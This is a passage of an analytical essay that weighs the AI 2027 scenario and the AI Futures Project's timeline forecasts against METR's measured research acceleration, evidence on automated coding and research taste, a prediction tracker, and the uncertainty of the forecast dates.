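None of this tests the model's third stage. Tadepalli points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, and that people who expect superintelligence much later usually think the obstacle comes after that point. An AI that does excellent AI research might still need years of data from medicine, business or politics to match experts in those fields. METR's report gives people who held that view in October no reason to abandon it.

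#### Why the model was surprised

Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in their model but couldn't reach strong conclusions. One of their leading candidates is that coding AI just short of the Automated Coder milestone may already speed up research a great deal, so crossing the milestone would matter less than the model assumed.

This would partly undo the team's December 2025 revision. The team had moved its dates years later largely because it expected less help from AI before full automation, and that help now seems to have come early. If METR is right, the team was more accurate on this point before it improved its model. That isn't a good reason to prefer the old model in general, because its dates depended so heavily on an assumed curve.

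### Had AI automated coding first?

In a strict stage sequence, the large speed-up should come after the first milestone, but it doesn't seem to have done so. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which handles well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. By November, its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running trained models efficiently (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). With those results, OpenAI can't replace its programmers. Its researchers would trade 40% of headcount for better AI, which is also far from all of the engineers.

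Anthropic is harder to judge. Kokotajlo's simple method from August treats coding as automated once AI makes programmers 20 times as fast. It assumes that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. He estimated the uplift at 2 in August, so reaching the threshold would take:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 ≈ 21 months, or May 2028

If the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in October is correct, and applies to coding, the wait is much shorter:

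log₂(19 ÷ 11) × 5 ≈ 4 months, or February 2027

Either way, Anthropic hadn't reached the milestone when METR measured the acceleration. The estimates differ by more than a year, even though people inside the company should be able to recognise the milestone. Even the company's own thresholds are hard to date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

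An early speed-up doesn't reverse the order of the milestones. By the original definitions, automated research includes automated coding, so it can't come first. The project's later definitions, which depend on whether a company would rather lose its human staff or its AI, make a reversal slightly more plausible. A company might prefer AI with brilliant judgement and mediocre coding to a human research team, but still prefer human programmers for coding alone.

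The real test of the stage order is whether AI masters coding before research taste. The evidence suggests that the two are improving together. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Lifland and colleagues mentioned in August, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks whose answers can be checked. When Lifland's team restricted its model to simulations that matched METR's estimate, AI in the median case had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. That date is an output of the model, so it can't confirm the model. It also wouldn't contradict AI 2027, which predicted that the first superhuman coder would have at least median taste. The order would be clearly reversed if AI chose experiments better than the best researchers while people still wrote important code, but no company has reported such a case.

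Different kinds of event can also move at different paces. In 2026, an independent tracker of 53 predictions from *AI 2027* listed 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, 4 as behind, and the rest as emerging or not yet testable. Its maintainer noticed that security risks were arriving before the general capabilities expected to produce them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown security flaws about a year before the scenario's Agent-2 gains comparable hacking skills, in early 2027.

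The pattern is tentative because only three predictions were ahead of schedule and one person runs the tracker, with AI agents gathering the evidence. It also doesn't concern the order of coding and research. But it matters for anyone using the scenario to prepare, because someone who stretched the whole timetable by a third would have expected the hacking later than the scenario predicted, and it came sooner.

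At least one step in AI 2027 wasn't necessary for AI research to speed up. The scenario's mid-2026 section describes the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and putting enormous resources behind them. The AI Futures Project conceded in August that this apparently hadn't happened, but AI research sped up anyway. Chinese consolidation could still affect how governments respond.

### How much to trust the dates

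Nobody can judge the main dates yet, because 2027 hasn't begun and the milestones are still ahead. The revisions show how sensitive the dates are. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved about two years earlier in eight months, and Lifland's moved by about as much. The ranges around the medians were also very wide. In August, Lifland's median was January 2030, but he put a 10% chance on the Automated Coder arriving by June 2027 and another 10% on its arriving after October 2070.

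The November forecast also uses several methods, but almost all of them depend on data from Anthropic. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives a Superhuman AI Researcher between July and the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's record of which research tasks it has automated gives late 2027, and the speed-ups reported by its staff give mid-2028. The full model, restricted to simulations with a speed-up of 1.7, gives February 2027. METR's estimate was the largest single influence on the authors. If the true speed-up is 1.3, several of the methods will be wrong together.

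Others who accept much of the same evidence are less sure. Mowshowitz (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in an accelerating trend can move the date a long way. Google DeepMind has returned to the top of public benchmarks while reporting less automation of its research than METR found at Anthropic, which Tadepalli takes as a sign that help from AI doesn't yet decide which company leads. This is only modest evidence for a slower timetable, because the companies' unreleased models may be further apart than their public ones.

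The forecast's great merit is that it can soon be checked. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher and without a deliberate slowdown, its central expectation will have failed, and saying that progress ran at 80% of the expected speed shouldn't rescue it. If companies do slow down, the date will go untested, because the forecast assumes they won't. Lifland and colleagues would prefer that result, since the update that forecasts the milestone also calls for an industry-wide pause to prevent it.
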